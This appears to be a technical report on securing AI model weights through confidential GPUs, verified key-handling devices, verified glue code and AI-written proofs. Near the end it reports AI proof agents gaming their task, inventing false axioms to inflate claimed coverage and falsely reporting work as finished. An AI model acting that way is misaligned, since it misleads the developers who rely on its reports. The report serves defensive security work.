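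Before GPUs encrypted traffic to and from the CPU, researchers reconstructed neural networks by monitoring the memory and PCIe connections. Encryption makes that much harder, but the sizes and timing of transfers might still reveal something about a model's architecture, which a thief would need in order to use stolen weights.

A proof of AES-GCM would not have exposed the leaks in the command queue, because the driver never passed the headers to the encryption function. To rule out these leaks, someone would have to specify everything the host is allowed to observe and then prove that the drivers and firmware reveal nothing more.

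The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, doesn't include a response from the company.

### Unencrypted links between GPUs

Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper servers, the GPUs exchange data through four switches, over fast connections called NVLink. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode places all eight GPUs and the switches inside one confidential virtual machine.

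This mode encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between one GPU and another. NVIDIA said in its announcement that it had removed NVLink encryption "to improve performance". An attacker would need physical access to the server or control of a switch to tap an NVLink connection, but could then read whatever crossed it, including any weights that one GPU copied to another. Attestation covers the switches' configuration in this mode, but it can't detect a probe on the wires.

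The *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's packaged confidential-containers design also list Protected PCIe on the H100 as a supported option, so a developer who buys such a system should check which links the "confidential" label covers.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs would require a separate key and separate nonces for each pair, and eight GPUs form 28 pairs. A GPU can't read another GPU's protected memory, so the sender would encrypt the data into a small unprotected area of its own memory. The receiver would then copy the ciphertext and decrypt it into its own protected memory.

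Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to introduce NVLink encryption. But in August 2025, NVIDIA's software supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, so there was no confidential traffic between Blackwell GPUs to encrypt. NVIDIA called this limit temporary. Until NVIDIA lifts it, a developer whose model needs several GPUs in one virtual machine has to use the older Hopper mode, which doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic or rotate keys.

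### Moving encryption into the PCIe hardware

Newer standards would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. Three protocols work together:

- SPDM authenticates the GPU and agrees the keys.
- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls when the GPU may join the virtual machine's trusted area and when it must leave.
- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and detects changes to it.

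The CPU needs matching features, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO. When a GPU joins, trusted software on the CPU checks its identity and firmware, and the virtual machine then accepts or rejects it. If the GPU is accepted, the CPU's memory-management hardware lets only that GPU reach the virtual machine's private memory. On Intel systems, a marker in each PCIe packet identifies trusted traffic.

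Direct access would simplify the software considerably. The queues could stay in private memory, and the CUDA driver would no longer need OpenSSL to encrypt each block. With a staging buffer, programmers have to decide which data to encrypt and can easily leave something out, as the plaintext queue headers show.

If circuits in the CPU and GPU did the encryption, a developer could no longer improve the link by substituting verified AES-GCM software. Verifying the circuits would require proofs about the chip designs, which only the manufacturers can readily provide. The weights would still be in plaintext in the CPU's protected memory before the transfer, so the loader and the rest of the virtual machine would remain part of the trusted computing base.

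The change isn't complete. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication, and its developers plan to add more. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still supported only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

### Decrypting only inside the accelerator

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose an encrypted path in which only the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) could decrypt the weights. Even an attacker who broke into the CPU's TEE would not find the weights there in plaintext.

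The draft sets several requirements for such an accelerator:

- It stores its keys in a dedicated secure component that the host can't access.
- It decides which parts of its memory the host may read, and the host can't override that decision.
- It blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and restores access only after encrypting the data again.
- It encrypts all traffic to other accelerators, including traffic over NVLink.
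- It runs only signed code, including the individual programs that carry out the model's calculations.
- It resists physical tampering wherever it holds plaintext, including in the compute cores.

The eight-GPU Hopper mode does not meet the requirement to encrypt traffic between accelerators. Blackwell does not meet the requirements on memory control and signed code because it depends on the CPU's TEE. The draft also calls for buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example by confirming that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

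Signed code alone wouldn't keep the weights secret, because a compromised host could combine approved programs that are harmless on their own. For example, the host could use a program that copies data within the GPU's memory to put the weights in an output area. It could then run a second program, which encrypts the contents of that area and sends them to a user, with an account the attacker controls as the recipient. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

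They suggest two defences. The first is used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that programs run in an approved order, and the CPU is left out of the trusted computing base. The second is to combine many small operations into a few larger programs, then verify that none of these can leak data, alone or in combination. Developers could do this without waiting for a chip manufacturer, though it might make their software more complicated. A small, fixed set of programs would also be a much more realistic target for machine-checked proofs than the whole CUDA system.

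The hardware requirements will take longer to meet. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to develop, so AI developers have to influence chip designs early. The researchers aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time to change an existing accelerator design.

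## Has a complete key-handling system ever been verified?

Researchers have verified several small systems that hold a secret key and use it on request, and some of the proofs extend to the processor's circuits. None checks an attestation report and then unwraps a data key, but they contain many of the parts needed for a device that does, and their measurements allow a rough estimate of its speed.

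### Ironclad Apps

In *Ironclad Apps* (2014), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues verified a full stack of server software: an operating system kernel, drivers, code for SHA, HMAC and RSA, and four applications. One hashes passwords, and another is a notary that signs documents in order. The team wrote the software in Dafny and proved properties of the low-level code that the machine runs.

According to Microsoft's *Ironclad*, a remote user gets a guarantee that every instruction run on the machine follows a formal specification of the application. The user relies on secure hardware to confirm that the machine is running the verified application, much as a KMS relies on attestation.

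Ironclad's proofs assume that the processor executes instructions correctly, and they don't cover how long execution takes. Ironclad also replaces the whole operating system. That's reasonable for a machine with one job, but an inference server needs Linux and NVIDIA's driver.

### Knox and Parfait: nothing beyond the specification

A hardware security module has much less to verify than a server because it has only a few commands. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues presented Parfait, a framework for proving that such a device leaks nothing beyond what its specification allows. They built one device that signs certificates with ECDSA and another that hashes passwords, and verified each on two processors.

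The signer's specification is about 40 lines of F*. An `Initialize` command stores the signing key, a `Sign` command returns a signature, and no command returns the key.

Parfait's main theorem compares the real chip with an imaginary program called an emulator, which has no direct access to the key and can only send commands to the specification and read the responses. The developer has to prove that some emulator can reproduce every signal on the chip's output wires, at every clock cycle, whatever an attacker puts on the input wires. An attacker watching the real wires therefore learns nothing beyond what the specification's responses would reveal.

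The proof would fail if the signing code took one extra cycle whenever the key was odd, because the emulator doesn't have the key and couldn't reproduce the timing. It would also fail if the compiler added a branch on the key, or if the processor multiplied some secret numbers faster than others. HACL*'s proofs of secret independence assume that multiplication always takes the same time, which isn't true of Arm's Cortex-M3.

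Knox, the team's earlier framework, proved the same kind of theorem in one step from specification to circuit. It couldn't handle public-key cryptography, because a solver couldn't connect the mathematics of ECDSA directly to millions of clock cycles. Parfait divides the proof across five levels: specification, Low* code, C, assembly and circuit. The team proved in Rocq that if the guarantee holds between each level and the next, it holds from specification to circuit. This let them reuse HACL*'s code and proofs, and compile the C with CompCert, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof.

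To compare the assembly with the circuit, a tool executes both symbolically, side by side. At regular points, it uses a solver to check whether matching registers hold the same value. If they do, it replaces the formulas for both registers with one new symbol, which keeps the formulas from growing too large. For the signer on Ibex, a processor from the open-source OpenTitan security chip, this took 80 hours and hundreds of millions of solver queries.

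The Ibex signer has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, the language that describes its circuits. The developer had to write only about 310 lines for the hardware proof. Once the framework existed, adding the password hasher and moving to the second processor each took two hours of work.

The finished signer produces only 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices, although those use different processors. Most of the slowdown comes from compiling with CompCert, since the same code compiled with GCC produces 8.1 signatures per second.

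Users still have to trust:

- the specification, and a short description of how a well-behaved client talks to the device
- the proof tools, including F*, Z3 and the KaRaMeL translator
- several arguments on paper that connect the machine-checked proofs to each other.

The theorem doesn't cover power consumption, heat or radio emissions. It applies to a modified Ibex processor, in which the team replaced the multiplier and removed a type of reset that Knox doesn't support. Athalye and colleagues say that verifying Intel and AMD server processors would require new techniques.

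### One theorem for a whole server

Parfait's paper arguments are a weak point because nothing checks them automatically. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) avoids them by proving a single theorem in Rocq about everything installed on a small server. When the server receives a network message with valid public-key authentication, it changes one bit of state, which could, for example, open a garage door.

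The theorem describes machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. It covers the arithmetic from Fiat-Crypto, the code that reads packets, and a fixed limit on memory use. Users don't have to trust a compiler or any proof tool except Rocq's kernel. Erbsen and colleagues used very different proof methods for different layers, but they found that productivity varied widely and don't recommend all of the methods.

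This proof covers the software down to machine code, but not the processor. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, included the processor but verified a simpler program. The server's theorem also covers only the correctness of results, not timing. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) showed how to carry proofs of secret independence through a verified compiler in the same style.

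Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, extended timing proofs to hardware circuits. Lau verified a small RISC-V processor against a contract that lists what may affect its timing, such as memory addresses and branch outcomes. A verified checker then confirmed, in under a second, that none of these factors depended on a secret in a compiled program for the Salsa20 cipher. Together, the two results prove that the attacker observes the same signals at every clock cycle, whatever the secret is.

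The hardware proof also exposed a gap in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address held in a special register, so writes to that register can affect timing. Earlier work on constant-time RISC-V software did not account for this. Lau couldn't complete the proof without adding a rule for these writes to the contract.

Lau's processor predicts branches and executes instructions speculatively, which Parfait's simpler processors mostly avoid. But it supports only part of the RISC-V instruction set, and the proof assumes that memory behaves as modelled. A 200-line program that prints the design in SystemVerilog is also unverified. The Salsa20 theorem would have to be changed to cover an unwrapping device. Such a device has to output a ciphertext that depends on the data key, so its theorem must allow that output, as Parfait's does.

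Galois took a looser approach in its SHAVE project. It built a RISC-V encryption device with an assurance case covering the hardware, firmware and software. An assurance case is a structured argument that can combine proofs with other evidence.

### Measured boot

A device that holds a wrapping key also needs a safe way to start. DICE is an industry standard for measured boot, in which each layer of startup code hashes the next layer before running it. Gordon and Weinhold (2025), in *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader*, describe the steps. Layer n derives a key kₙ from its own secret, then uses that key and the hash to create the next layer's secret:

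secretₙ₊₁ = F(kₙ, hash of layer n+1)

It must then delete its own secret and kₙ. If an attacker changes layer 2, that layer and every later one receive different secrets, so the device can't pass as the original. But if layer 1 fails to delete its secret, a compromised layer 2 can impersonate it.

DICE*, a 2021 implementation in F*, has proofs of functional correctness, memory safety and secret independence, and includes verified code for creating certificates. On a microcontroller, it started up about as quickly as an unverified version.

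In a much narrower project, Gordon and Weinhold used Verus to show that each layer of an existing Rust bootloader clears its data before the next one starts. This took only 0.56 lines of proof per line of code, but the proof assumes that the layers derive their secrets correctly. It also relies on 53 lines of unverified assembly to clear the stack and registers, which removes the last copies of a secret.

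A newer standard, the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), keeps the secrets in one service that performs operations for the other layers. Ramananandro and colleagues joined their verified parsers to an existing verified DPE, so proofs cover both reading a request and acting on it. The result is fairly close to a small KMS. The main difference is that a DPE produces evidence about its own device, while a KMS must check evidence from other devices.

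### VeriSMo: protecting secrets from the guest's operating system

AMD SEV-SNP lets a small security module run inside a confidential virtual machine with more privileges than the machine's operating system. If the module holds a key, an attacker who takes over that operating system can't simply read the key from memory. In *VeriSMo*, Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) used Verus to verify a module of this kind written in Rust. The module manages secrets, measures software as it runs and protects code integrity.

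The hypervisor makes this hard to prove, because it can interrupt the module and change the state of the hardware at any moment. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the proof into two layers, one for interference from the hypervisor and the other for parts of the module running at the same time. While working on the proof, they found that AMD's own design for such modules was missing a requirement for keeping the virtual machine's memory confidential.

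VeriSMo has about two lines of proof for each line of code and runs about as fast as a comparable module in C. Checking the full proof takes several minutes. Users have to trust Verus, the Rust compiler, AMD's hardware and firmware, and a small amount of startup assembly.

An unverified module, Coconut-SVSM, is closer to handling the keys for model weights. KVM Forum's *Coconut-SVSM* (2024) describes work to give the module encrypted storage that survives a restart. Early in startup, the module attests itself and receives the decryption key. Adding the same feature to VeriSMo would let a verified module receive a data key. The loader, GPU driver and plaintext weights would still be in the ordinary guest system, though.

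### What would a verified unwrapping device need?

Parfait is probably the best starting point, because its theorem allows a device to send out results that depend on a secret. After setup, the device would need only two commands:

```
Challenge:
    counter = counter + 1
    return HMAC(challenge_key, counter)

Unwrap(report, wrapped_key):
    if a known chip signed the report
       and it contains the latest challenge
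       and it lists only approved software:
        data_key = decrypt(wrapping_key, wrapped_key)
        return encrypt(public key in report, data_key)
    otherwise return Refused
```

The developer could store the public keys of its own chips during setup, so the device wouldn't need to validate certificate chains. A 32-byte X25519 key and a 32-byte challenge exactly fit in the 64 bytes available in AMD's report. A post-quantum ML-KEM key is too long to fit, so the report would contain a hash of the key and the challenge instead.

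HACL* already has code for HMAC and X25519, and Parfait's signer already computes an HMAC of a counter. Two other choices are more awkward:

- Encryption: EverCrypt's verified AES-GCM runs only on x86, and Ibex is a RISC-V processor. The developer could wrap the data key with ChaCha20-Poly1305 instead.
- Signatures: Parfait's signer uses P-256, which suits Intel's reports. AMD's reports use P-384, so they would need additional verified code.

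Parfait treats everything in the device's stored state as secret, including the list of approved software. If the code stopped searching when it found a match, its running time would depend on the list and the proof would fail. The code could instead search the whole list every time, or the developer could put the list in read-only memory, which Parfait treats as public. Read-only memory would also prevent anyone from editing the list from a stolen administrator account, but every update to the loader would require new firmware.

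A corrupted wrapped key causes a similar problem, since the device can detect the corruption only by using the wrapping key. The device would have to continue anyway, encrypting a dummy value and then blanking out the result. Parfait's signer does much the same when it can't produce a valid signature.

If one unwrapping took as much computation as five signatures, it would take about 4.5 seconds on the Ibex device. This delay hardly matters for a server that spends minutes loading a model. But if 1,000 servers restarted together, one device would need about 76 minutes to serve them, so a large operator would want several. Spare devices would also protect against losing the only copy of the wrapping key. The proof would involve about 455 million clock cycles and take about 17 days at the speed of the earlier check.

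Reviewers would still have to check the specification for omissions, such as a missing challenge, but they would only need to read a few dozen lines of rules and the definitions of the report format and the cryptography. The device would also need physical protection.

### Why a cloud KMS is much harder

| | Unwrapping device | Cloud KMS |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | One | Many |
| Commands | Set up, challenge, unwrap | Also create, replace and disable keys, edit policies and log requests |
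| Access rules | A fixed list of chips and software | Policies that customers can change at any time |
| Requests | One at a time | Many at once, across many machines |

Policy checking alone is a large project. The authorization engine that Chakarov and colleagues verified for AWS has more code than all the software in Parfait's signer. The unverified Java code that manages AWS's domain keys is about six times as long as that engine.

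When a system serves many customers, the theorem must also rule out leaks between them. For example, a customer whose requests slow down might be able to tell when another customer is loading a model. Parfait's specifications don't address this because they describe a device that handles one command at a time.

Lau gives a specification that could serve for the processor's part of the problem, and uses model weights on a shared server as an example of what it could protect. It requires programs that share a machine to behave as if each ran on its own machine, connected only by an agreed channel. Lau proved that a small multicore RISC-V design meets this requirement. A cloud KMS would need the same guarantee for its server processors, and for the network, storage and databases that its customers share.

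## Can the code that joins verified parts be verified?

Developers can verify much of this joining code, but few have. Some of it depends on facts that no proof about software can establish, such as whether a random seed was unpredictable.

Verifying a component means proving that if its precondition holds before a call, its postcondition holds afterwards. When a loader passes the result of verified component A to verified component B, the combination is correct only if A's postcondition implies B's precondition. Neither component's proof covers that implication, so someone has to prove it separately or check it by reading the code.

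### A Rust program that calls C

Suppose a developer writes the program that encrypts the weights in Rust, and uses a verified C routine for AES-GCM. A short wrapper connects them:

```
fn encrypt(key: &Key, nonce: &[u8; 12], input: &[u8],
           output: &mut [u8], tag: &mut [u8; 16]) {
    unsafe {
        gcm_encrypt(key, nonce.as_ptr(), input.as_ptr(), input.len(),
                    output.as_mut_ptr(), tag.as_mut_ptr());
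    }
}
```

Rust normally stops a program from misusing memory. It can't inspect C code, so the call has to go in an `unsafe` block, where the programmer takes over that responsibility. The C proof holds only if the wrapper and its callers meet these preconditions:

| Precondition | Does the Rust compiler check it? |
|---|---|
| Every pointer leads to valid memory | Yes, because the wrapper takes references |
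| Input and output don't overlap | Yes, because `&mut` gives exclusive access |
| The output buffer is at least as long as the input | No |
| The program has initialised the key | Only if the `Key` type can't exist uninitialised |
| The nonce is new for this key | No |
| The processor has the instructions that the routine uses | No |
| The Rust declaration of `gcm_encrypt` matches the C function | No |

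If the input is 4,096 bytes long and the output buffer only 1,000, the C code writes 3,096 bytes into the memory after the buffer. The wrapper also ignores the C function's error code, so if EverCrypt failed to encrypt because the processor lacked the right instructions, this program would send whatever the output buffer already contained.

A better wrapper would compare the lengths, check the error code, and keep the key and a nonce counter in one object that callers can't copy. A tool such as Verus could then prove that the counter never repeats while the program runs. That proof wouldn't cover a second server using the same key, or an operator restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot with an old counter value. Using a new data key for each run would prevent nonce reuse in both cases.

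Calls into assembly have the same problem. The developers of s2n-bignum warn that some of its functions forbid overlapping buffers, while others accept buffers that are either identical or completely separate. They check these rules by hand wherever AWS-LC calls the functions. A script compares the C declarations with the formal specifications, but it catches only simple mismatches, such as a wrong number of arguments. Lin and colleagues limited the code that needs this kind of review in Verdict by having the compiler reject `unsafe` outside the glue code.

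Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues (2025) showed in *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications* that glue code can itself be verified. They verified part of Sandwich, a Rust library that sets up OpenSSL for other programs. OpenSSL is easy to misuse because it reports some certificate errors in a separate flag, even when the main function returns success.

The team used hax to translate about 1,500 lines of Rust into F*, and attached contracts to the OpenSSL functions. One precondition allows the program to set a minimum TLS version only if it's the version in the user's configuration. A postcondition records that the program has set the certificate-checking mode. The contract on Sandwich's top-level function requires this record whenever the function succeeds, so F* rejects any version of the code that skips the call to set the mode. F* checked everything in a few seconds,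 although people had to annotate every function between the top-level one and the OpenSSL calls.

The proof assumes that OpenSSL does what the contracts say. The postcondition alone also wouldn't rule out a later call that changed the mode again. Still, a KMS developer could use this technique to prove that the program never releases a data key without first checking the attestation report that came with the request.

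### Choosing code for the processor

Fast libraries contain several versions of each routine and choose one when the program runs. libcrux's faulty Arm substitute code caused trouble because the library never selected it on the developers' own machines.

Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified this choice more thoroughly in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026). They worked on SymCrypt, Windows' main cryptographic library, which Microsoft is gradually moving from C to Rust. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, the language the proofs are written in.

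When SymCrypt starts, C code detects the processor's features and sets a flag for each. The proofs treat each flag as an unknown value that never changes. Every function that uses AVX2 instructions requires the AVX2 flag to be on as a precondition, so each caller has to prove that it checked the flag first. The proofs also cover every version of a function that the program might choose. The C code that sets the flags is unverified, and a wrong flag would probably crash the program.

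The assumption that flags never change matters for AES-GCM, which may prepare its key tables differently depending on the processor. If a flag changed between preparing the tables and using them, the code could read them in the wrong format.

The team also had to describe what the special instructions do. It wrote 122 of its 133 descriptions as ordinary Rust functions, which it could run to compare their results with those of real processors. The other 11 are axioms, mostly about instructions that perform a step of AES or SHA-2.

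### Random numbers

A random number generator expands a short seed into as many bytes as a program needs. The expansion is deterministic, so a generator with 2¹⁵ possible seeds can produce at most 2¹⁵ different 256-bit keys, and an attacker could try them all in moments.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* cites a 2008 case in which Debian found that its own change to OpenSSL had made keys guessable. The change had removed code that mixed unpredictable data into the random number generator. A proof about that code would have caught the mistake, but it wouldn't have helped if the operating system had supplied predictable data.

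Proofs of random number generators therefore assume a good seed. Amazon's proof for s2n-tls covers the step that expands the seed. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a project in which AI agents wrote verified security software in the Ada/SPARK language. That software gets its random bytes from Linux, and the proofs cover only the code that requests them. A developer can prove that a program asks for enough random bytes, stops if the request fails and never uses the generator before seeding it.

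The loader needs good random numbers for the key pair in its attestation report. If the host could predict the private key, it could decrypt the KMS's reply and obtain the data key. The host controls the devices whose timing an operating system normally uses as a source of randomness, so a confidential virtual machine depends heavily on the processor's own random number instruction, which outsiders can't inspect.

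### Erasing keys and plaintext

A program should overwrite a key after its last use. Compilers often remove the code that does this, because writing to memory that the program never reads again doesn't affect its results. For the same reason, a functional-correctness proof can succeed whether or not the program erases the key.

SymCrypt erases secrets with a function that uses external code to stop the compiler from removing the write. Ho and colleagues couldn't translate this function into Lean, so they replaced it with an axiom that it sets every element of an array to zero. The axiom doesn't cover other copies of the secret. A compiler may have put part of the key in a register or on the stack, and AES code expands a 256-bit key into 240 bytes of round keys, where the first 32 bytes are the key itself.

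Only a proof about machine code that covers every register and memory location the program used can rule out leftover copies. The host can't read leftovers inside a TEE, so erasure there mainly protects against someone who later breaks into the TEE. It protects the data key much better than the weights, because the weights have to stay in GPU memory while the model runs.

### Compilers that add branches

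Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often compilers undo protections against timing attacks. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM at different optimisation levels. They then ran the compiled code with different secret keys and looked for differences in the branches taken and memory addresses used, excluding leaks already present in the source code.

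Of 5,716 compiled libraries, 429 had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 had at least one memory access that did. These figures don't measure the rate in deployed software, because the team chose unusual combinations on purpose. The team also didn't assess whether attackers could exploit each leak.

HACL*'s code for P-256 was among those affected, despite its proof of secret independence. One function copies either x or y to r, depending on a secret condition. It first computes a mask that is all ones or all zeros, then combines the values without branching:

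r = (y AND mask) OR (x AND NOT mask)

LLVM's optimiser recognised this pattern as a choice between two values. On 32-bit Arm, some versions produced code that picks the address of x or y and then loads from it, so the memory address reveals the condition. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86, they produced a branch. HACL*'s proof covers the C code, so it remained valid.

The team reported no such leaks in HACL*'s X25519 or ChaCha20-Poly1305, the parts a loader is most likely to use, and found fewer problems overall on 64-bit x86 and Arm. But on both processor types, LLVM added a secret-dependent memory access to BearSSL, another library written to resist timing attacks. The tests compared only eight runs per algorithm, so they could have missed rarer leaks.

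Division causes a similar problem. Conoly and colleagues describe exploitable flaws in implementations of Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM. In these implementations, compilers used a division instruction whose running time depends on the numbers being divided.

One solution is to check the compiled program. *DALC-CT (2026)* recommends this because LLVM alone has more than a hundred optimisation flags, and different combinations produce different code. *FreeSBee (2026)* removes timing leaks during compilation, then analyses the finished program and measures its running time. SymCrypt's developers also test compiled code for leaks.

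A compiler with a suitable proof gives a stronger guarantee. Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, has a verified compiler and supports proofs of resistance to timing attacks. This protection need not slow the code down. Ho and colleagues found that a Jasmin version of ML-KEM was the fastest verified implementation they tested, two to three times as fast as SymCrypt's C code for encapsulation and decapsulation.

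According to s2n-bignum's developers, newer Arm and Intel processors guarantee constant timing for certain instructions only when software turns on a special mode. AMD offers no equivalent. The operating system or a library has to turn the mode on, and a proof about a primitive assumes that the timing is constant.

Compilers can also interfere with code already verified at the machine level. a16z crypto's *Formal verification of field kernels* describes a Rust program containing assembly routines verified in HOL Light. A checker compares one compiled copy of each routine with the verified version, byte by byte on Linux. In normal use, though, the compiler inserts the assembly into larger functions, and the developers still trust the compiler to put the right values in the right registers.

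### The build behind the approved hash

A KMS compares hashes of compiled software, but most proofs are about source code. Operators therefore need evidence that the approved hash belongs to an image built from the proved source. Without it, an attacker who controlled the build machine could add code that leaks the weights, and the KMS would approve the malicious image's hash.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same image. Several parties build it independently and compare the results. Compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the TEE image must all be reproducible, because a timestamp added at any stage would change the hash.

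Without a reproducible build, reviewers can use binary analysis tools to compare the image with its source, which takes more work and is less conclusive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries the program needs, since any third-party component could introduce a flaw. They cite a 2016 talk that described build tools for TEE programs being sent over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

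A reproducible build doesn't show that the compiler is correct, because everyone who uses the same compromised compiler will get the same malicious image. The developer should also rerun any machine-code proofs on the bytes in the final image, because s2n-bignum's proofs, like mlkem-native's, may not cover a reassembled copy.

### What a verified loader could guarantee

A developer could aim to prove that the loader:

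- passes on the complete, correctly ordered weights, or nothing at all
- uses the data key only to decrypt the file, and erases it afterwards
- reveals nothing about the weights to the host.

The last property needs a precise definition. Let N(w, p) be everything the loader sends to the host, including when it sends it, for weights w and public information p, such as the file's length. The loader reveals nothing if

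N(w, p) = N(w′, p) for any two sets of weights w and w′ of the same length.

A loader that printed the first weight in an error message would fail, because the message would depend on the weight. A loader that requested each chunk by number and checked it before requesting the next could pass.

The guarantee ends when the loader passes the weights to the inference program. That program, the operating system and the GPU driver can all read them. A user who exploits a bug in the inference program with a malformed request can copy the weights out of memory, even though every theorem about the loader still holds.

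The same definition can't apply unchanged to the inference program, because the program's answers have to depend on the weights. Its specification would have to allow those answers and forbid any other leak of information about the weights, which is much harder to state. Even the permitted answers reveal a little about the model.

Keeping the weights in a separate process would help only if the inference program couldn't read them back from the GPU. A simpler safeguard is to limit how fast the server can send data. At 1 MB per second, copying a 2 TB model would take about 23 days, whatever the inference program did.

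### Combining theorems from different provers

A loader might combine AES-GCM verified in F*, elliptic-curve arithmetic verified in HOL Light, file handling verified in Dafny and certificate checks verified in Verus. None of these tools can read the others' proofs. They also model memory differently. s2n-bignum's HOL Light model treats memory as one long array of bytes in which every address exists, while F* tracks which arrays the program has allocated and Verus relies on Rust's ownership rules.

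Developers usually copy a theorem from one verification tool to another by hand. To call an s2n-bignum routine from code verified in Verus, a developer would write the routine's preconditions and postconditions in Verus and mark them as trusted. If the developer left out the precondition about overlapping buffers, Verus would accept a call that the routine's HOL Light theorem doesn't cover. AWS copies limits between HOL Light and CBMC in much the same way for ML-KEM.

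EverCrypt's developers avoided this by embedding both their C and assembly languages in F*. Other projects have also brought their proofs into one tool:

- *libshrincs (2026)*, a C library for digital signatures, has a proof that the code matches a specification and another that the specified scheme resists forgery. Both use the same specification in Rocq, so no one has to copy it.
- SymCrypt's ML-KEM specification in Lean refers directly to its SHA-3 specification. The proof therefore covers the calls from one algorithm to the other. The team went on to verify an experimental version of HPKE that combines several such algorithms.
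- *Bignum-Lean* is an attempt to move s2n-bignum's proofs from HOL Light to Lean.

Another approach is to translate the specifications. Apple has published ML-KEM and ML-DSA code with proofs for its corecrypto library. As Ho and colleagues describe the method, SAW connects the C code to a Cryptol specification, and a translation tool converts that specification for the Isabelle prover, where Apple's engineers compare it with a formal version of the standard. Users have to trust the tool, but it is less likely than a person to omit a condition.

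### AI-written proofs

AI has made proofs much cheaper, which could help most with joining code, since every product needs its own. In 2025, SandboxAQ and Cryspen still annotated Sandwich by hand. By 2026, AI agents were writing most of the proofs in several projects:

| Project | What the AI proved | Reported cost | Who was responsible for the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymCrypt | Correct results and no crashes for 16,680 lines of Rust | A few dollars per line | People and AI wrote it; people reviewed it |
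| CryptoProver, on curve25519-dalek | Correct results for elliptic-curve code that Signal uses | $466.99 | People wrote the top-level specification |
| CryptoProver, on chacha20 | Correct results for the portable code | $4.14 | People wrote it |
| Ada/SPARK collection | Correct results for hashes, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in the rest | €150 and 16 hours of supervision for three of the modules | AI wrote it; a person reviewed it |

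At three dollars per line, the SymCrypt proofs would cost about $50,000. The agents wrote around 125,000 lines of proof. Early in the project, one layer of ML-KEM took the team six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* says that test builds of Windows already use the verified ML-KEM and SHA-3 code.

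SymCrypt's proofs also cover AES-GCM, and the project targets both x86-64 and 64-bit Arm. SymCrypt could fill the gap that EverCrypt and AWS-LC leave on Arm servers, but the complete AES-GCM routine is still experimental and slower than OpenSSL's.

The proofs found real bugs. One was in a function for FrodoKEM that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers without branching. Like the tag comparison, it combines all the differences into a number d, which is zero only if the lists match. It then subtracts 1, shifts the 32-bit result right by 8 bits and keeps the lowest byte. The answer should be 255 for a match and 0 otherwise. But if d is 65,535, the calculation is

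65,534 ÷ 256 = 255, rounded down,

so the function reports a match between two different lists. Shifting by 16 bits fixes it.

AI agents also cheat. In an early run, CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of curve25519-dalek. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. Under one of these axioms, any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs had caused proofs elsewhere to fail. The prompt had forbidden both, so the developers replaced those instructions with automatic checks. The same AI model, run without CryptoProver's checks and tools, cost $1,117.17 and reported that it had finished when seven errors remained.

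Automatic checks can't determine whether a specification is right. In the Ada/SPARK project, an agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, and swapped two inputs when deriving the session keys. Every proof succeeded and the handshake appeared to work, because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. The mistake became apparent only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted packet with OpenSSH.

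None of these projects used AI to prove secret independence, so their code needs separate checks for timing leaks. People also still have to review the specifications. SymCrypt's specifications are 2,827 lines long, including the axioms about processor instructions, while the published standards contain more than 25,000 lines of text.
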